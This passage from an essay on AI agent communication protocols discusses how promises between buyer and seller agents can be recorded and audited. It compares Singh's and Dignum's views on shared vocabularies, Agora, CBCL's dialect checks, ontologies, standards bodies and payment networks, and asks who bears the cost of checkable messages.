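The parties can settle the first point in advance with another commitment. If the seller agrees to refund $30 for each day of delay, the monitor can work out on 20 June that the seller owes $240. But a seller that ignored one commitment may ignore this one too. Taking the amount off the price is safer, because the buyer then owes $2,760 on delivery and doesn't depend on the seller for a refund. This works only if the buyer hasn't paid yet. A buyer who paid in advance would need someone else to hold the payment until delivery, or a marketplace, card company or court with power over the seller.

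AP2 and Liu's framework both provide evidence of whether a commitment was kept, but leave the consequences of a breach to others. AP2 supplies signed records that payment networks can use to decide who is liable. Liu leaves it to each person to decide how much a broken promise matters, since a long-standing supplier may deserve more patience than a stranger. Other buyers could also check a seller's record before they order, which would punish unreliable sellers without a court. But a seller can present records of 50 genuine, countersigned deliveries and leave out the chairs, and those records would not reveal the omission, a weakness Liu concedes.

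## Who should define the meanings, and what would get them adopted?

A few message labels, such as offer, accept and inform, could be the same everywhere. Each trade will probably have to define the rest itself, because the same words create different obligations in different settings. Companies are likely to adopt checkable messages where they benefit directly, or where an organization with power over them, such as a payment network, requires it.

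### One vocabulary or many?

Singh's argument against a universal vocabulary, in the collection by Chopra and colleagues, starts from a price quote. The same number does different things in different places:

| Setting | What the quoted price does | What the sender answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market | Reports the last trade | The accuracy of the report |
| Shop | Makes a firm offer | Selling at that price |
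| Auction | Reports the latest bid and gives precedence to anyone who exceeds it | The report and the precedence |
| Sale with a guarantee | Makes a firm offer and a promise about quality | Selling at that price, and the quality |

Singh thought practice was too varied for a universal language with a fixed list of labels, such as one for reports and another for offers. He advised researchers to stop looking for definitions that hold everywhere.

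In the same collection, Dignum gives the best reason for a fixed list of message types. If every agent uses the same few types with agreed meanings, an agent can work out which one suits a situation even when it doesn't know the other agent's protocol. Agents that can invent labels freely have to agree on the protocol first. A universal vocabulary therefore most helps agents that haven't dealt with each other before, provided they agree on what its terms mean.

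Singh's alternative is to standardise how communities change their vocabularies. Each community would keep its own standard and define every message by its effect on commitments, using three shared operations:

- **Add** a new message, after checking that no existing one has the same meaning. A group that shares equipment might add "sublease a resource", which assigns the holder's claim to someone else.
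- **Specialise** a message for a narrower setting. "Sublease a durable resource" also commits the new user to return it afterwards.
- **Generalise** a message to cover several settings. If furniture sellers and lighting sellers both treat a quote as a firm offer, they could adopt one definition for both trades.

Singh saw that extensions could multiply until no standard was left, as had happened with KQML's dialects. The check for duplicates can help prevent this, but someone has to run it. If a community makes extensions too difficult, however, its members will use existing messages for new purposes, and an auditor will find messages of all kinds labelled "inform".

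Local standards can also cause misunderstandings between communities. A trader may quote a price to a shopkeeper as a report, while the shopkeeper takes it as an offer. To prevent this, the message would have to name its standard, and the shopkeeper would have to accept that standard before relying on the price.

### Agora: agents write the protocol

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, let the agents define their own standards. Their system, Agora, is built on protocol documents, which are plain-text descriptions of how to conduct one kind of exchange. In one demonstration, a tour company's agent needs forecasts from a weather service's agent:

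1. The first agent asks in English and gets an answer in English, so both sides have to run a language model.
2. As requests become frequent, the agents negotiate a protocol document. A question must contain a location and a date. An answer must contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of the words "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" and "snowy".
3. Each agent's model writes a short program to handle its side.
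4. Each later message contains the document's hash, the data, and a list of places to download the document. The two programs handle these messages without a language model.

Negotiating the document and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the setup recovered its cost by the third exchange. In a larger test, 85 assistant agents sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and hotel rooms. The agents could share their documents through three databases. The requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in English alone. These are 2024 prices for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B, which newer models have long since surpassed.

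The industry then took a different route with MCP, which appeared a month after Agora, and A2A, which followed about five months later. Both have people agree on a common message envelope in advance. Companies can add definitions through A2A's extensions, but developers normally write these too. Most of the 18 protocols that *Beyond Message Passing* reviewed in 2026 still had little built-in support for clarifying or verifying what a message means.

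An auditor could follow the weather exchange more easily after the negotiation than before it. The hash identifies the exact document in force, and the document specifies the units. But the agents decide where to store the document, so it may be lost. The document is also ordinary prose written by a model, possibly without any person reading it. It might define a "price" field without specifying whether the price is a firm offer.

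Agora also returns to natural language when a program fails unexpectedly, so the record is least precise where something went wrong. In the larger test, a restaurant's agent called a delivery agent, which checked the traffic with a third, and each agent knew only about its own exchanges. An auditor investigating a late meal would need each agent's log and every document those logs cite.

### CBCL: machine checks before a dialect is installed

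O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, also lets agents extend their language while they run, but limits what an extension can do. The Common Business Communication Language takes its name from a 1982 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy. It has eight core performatives, including tell, ask, reply and error. A dialect adds new message types, each with a template that translates it into core messages. One agent sends a dialect to another as an ordinary message, and the receiver installs it only if it passes three checks:

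| Check | Rule | Example of a dialect that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | No new message type may refer to itself, directly or through others | "Ping" expands to "pong", and "pong" expands to "ping" |
| Resource limits | The dialect must declare limits within fixed maximums, such as 64 levels of nesting and 8,192 characters of expanded text | It asks for 10,000 characters |
| Protected core | No dialect may redefine a core performative | It redefines "tell" as a command to delete a database table |

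These rules keep the grammar simple enough that every valid message has exactly one structure, so two programs that follow the grammar can't parse the same message differently. Attackers have exploited such mismatches in other systems. O'Connor used the proof checker Lean to prove that every valid message still has only one structure however many dialects an agent installs. The checks are also fast, with a dialect definition taking about a millionth of a second to process.

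The proofs cover the form of a message but not its meaning, as O'Connor acknowledges. In one example, a logistics dialect's "track-shipment" message expands into a "tell" message to a tracking service, with the content "shipment-request" and a package number. An auditor can repeat this expansion exactly. But the expanded message is labeled "tell" even though it looks like a request, and nothing in it defines "shipment-request". CBCL messages can also contain quoted English, so an agent could put a vague promise inside a valid message.

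Dialects can include worked examples to convey their intended meaning. A receiving agent is supposed to run these and check that it gets the same expansion, which would catch a faulty template but not a different idea of what counts as "delivered". Following Singh, O'Connor treats installing a dialect as a public commitment to its declared meaning, so an agent that uses a term differently is in breach. But the commitment covers only what the dialect declares. If its one example of a quote doesn't show whether the seller can withdraw it, an auditor can't tell whether withdrawing it is a breach.

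O'Connor argues that if agents use languages whose validity no program can decide, "no monitor can reliably determine what they have agreed to do." This holds for a monitor that must process every message automatically, but courts interpret English contracts without such a program. A monitor could also track the purchase of the chairs using a few structured fields and ignore the rest of the conversation.

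Two gaps matter more in practice. CBCL's templates can't check that a reply belongs to the right earlier message, so the application has to do it. O'Connor is working on an addition in which each message includes a hash of the one before it. CBCL also has no defence against many redundant dialects. An agent rejects a second dialect with the same name and different content, but it will accept ten dialects with different names that each define a price quote slightly differently. In a simulation, a new dialect reached all 100 agents in about three rounds of messages.

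### Do agents still need ontologies?

The 2024 paper on Agora explains Marro's objection to ontology-based languages. An ontology can describe almost anything, but developers have to program each agent to use it. For example, an agent that receives the statement "the temperature is 38°C" needs code for both "temperature" and "Celsius". A language model has learned these concepts in training and usually doesn't need that code.

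Pınar Yolum, another contributor to the collection by Chopra and colleagues, expected communication to improve greatly once an ontology clearly defined a domain's concepts. Fornara and Colombetti recommended the web's ontology language, OWL, because free software for reasoning with it was already available. They admitted that OWL had no operators for time and was not designed for monitoring commitments. Monitoring a seller's deadline would therefore require more than an ontology.

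Without shared definitions, the meaning of a term can change unnoticed. According to *Beyond Message Passing*, current protocols often leave interpretation to prompts and custom code, which creates hidden maintenance work. A furniture seller could change what its agent means by "price" by editing the prompt, or accidentally by replacing the model. The buyer can't see the prompt, and the messages contain no schema version that would reveal the change.

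The history of the Semantic Web, the plan to make web pages machine-readable, supports both sides. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* attributes its failure mainly to cost, since nobody had a business reason to maintain large ontologies. Yet by 2016 more than 31% of web pages used Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things such as products and events. Websites probably adopted it because search engines displayed their pages better if they did.

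In a W3C mailing list reply to Mariani's complaint about reinventing the wheel, Moriondo (2025) suggested a minimal common standard between machine protocols and natural language. An MCP tool call, for example, could travel inside a FIPA "request", and developers could register new performatives as long as the original ones kept working. This would reuse FIPA's labels without its ontologies. The labels wouldn't help much with tool calls, though, because a lookup and a purchase would both be labelled "request".

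A sensible compromise is to define only the terms that decide who owes what, since a model can interpret a word like "chair" without an ontology. The buyer and seller need the same definitions of "price", "accepted" and "delivered".

### Who sets the standards now?

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the new foundation's first projects, including MCP, the agent software goose and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

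The foundation favours one general protocol for collaboration between agents, with others for particular domains. Granados expects new protocols to describe domain objects and wants A2A to provide clear places for them to connect. Commerce already works this way. An index of the Agentic AI Foundation's publications lists an article explaining that UCP, AP2, x402 and A2A each cover a different part of a purchase. It also lists a proposed format called CHAP, which records people's approvals, overrides and handoffs so that others can verify them. CHAP covers human decisions about an agent's work, not promises between different companies' agents.

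NIST, the US standards agency, has produced less so far. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out plans to support industry-led standards, reduce barriers between protocols, and fund research into identity and security. When the initiative began in February, NIST asked for comments on agent security and on its identity paper, and invited companies to register for listening sessions. NIST's guidelines will be voluntary.

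Volunteers in community groups do most of this work at the W3C. Moriondo describes a task force that collects what the new protocols have in common, as a starting point for anyone designing another. A separate group is working on WebMCP, which brings MCP into web browsers. Community groups can publish reports and specifications, but these are not official W3C standards.

Payment companies have gone further towards rules they can enforce. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* describes three of their systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, ties payment credentials to a particular agent, and Visa's network limits how much the agent may spend and at which kinds of merchant. Mastercard's Agent Pay focuses on subscriptions and small recurring payments. Stripe and OpenAI published an open specification for purchases through agents. All three cover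 permission to pay, so a seller's promise to deliver on time would need a separate definition.

### Lessons from three generations

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, which first appeared in July 2025, compares FIPA's agents, the Semantic Web and today's language-model agents. It draws seven lessons, each with a prediction:

| Lesson | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A standard must suit its surroundings in four ways: how agents establish meaning, exchange messages, reason and find each other | A protocol that fails on one of the four won't spread |
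| A standard must use the technology that is already common | MCP and A2A will fail if the web's technology changes and they don't |
| An open system needs a way to pay people | Protocols without a plan for payment will fail |
| The work of interpretation moved from platforms to data to models | It will move next to contracts that machines can verify |
| Central directories fail on the open web | MCP's registry will fail too |
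| Designers trade verifiability against flexibility | Research will turn to hybrids |
| Regulation now develops alongside the protocols | Protocols that ignore human oversight will be unusable in the EU |

The lesson about verifiability fits the history badly. No outsider could inspect the beliefs on which FIPA's formal logic relied, yet according to the lesson, that logic made messages as verifiable as possible. Yolum and Singh's commitment rules were both flexible and easier to check. Verifiability depends most on whether a definition refers to public facts.

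JADE never implemented FIPA's formal meanings, so programmers were also the first who had to interpret messages. The comparison includes a prediction that by 2028 at least half of public MCP servers will require signed tool descriptions. A signature would show who wrote the description "gets price", but not whether the price is an offer.

Using common technology clearly helps, but it wasn't enough for FIPA, which added support for HTTP and still didn't spread. The lesson about directories is doubtful because FIPA's directories had few agents to list, and search engines show that a central index can work for the whole web. The lesson about regulation is weaker now that the EU has postponed both the logging duty and its human oversight rules for high-risk systems.

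A protocol's adoption seems to depend less on a payment feature than on whether the people who do the work get something back. MCP's registry listed more than 3,000 tool servers by early 2026, although MCP had no built-in way to charge for them. Companies could bill their customers under ordinary contracts, or offer a free tool to attract users to a paid service. Schema.org didn't pay websites either, but their owners also got something back for the work.

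### Who gains and who pays?

In the sale of the chairs, the buyer gains most from a checkable delivery date, while the seller has to pay for software that records it and take responsibility for late deliveries. A reliable seller might accept this because a firm promise can win customers, but an unreliable one would rather write "early next week". If buyers don't ask for firm dates, neither seller has to offer them.

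Structured messages cost less to process, which gives both sides a reason to use them whether or not they care about audits. In the larger test, Agora saved about three cents per request. That adds up for a weather service that answers millions of questions, but it is trivial on a $3,000 order. Agora also uses natural language only for rare exchanges. If cost is the only incentive, routine lookups will therefore tend to have the clearest records and unusual deals the vaguest, even though disputes over unusual deals are more likely and more expensive.

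Payment companies are better placed to change this. They already handle complaints about purchases, so clear records would save them work, and they can make a field compulsory for merchants who want to be paid. Some also have a say in the protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced American Express, Global Payments and JPMorgan Chase among its new members in February. Membership doesn't show that they want delivery dates in a standard format. A rule from a card network would also cover only purchases that go through that network.

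Insurers might have a similar interest in deals outside the card networks. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* suggests they could cover losses from an agent's mistakes and publish the terms in a form that other agents can read. An insurer that could check what an agent had promised would settle claims more easily. It could then charge the furniture seller a lower premium if the seller used messages with a clear price and deadline, which would give the seller a reason to pay for such messages.
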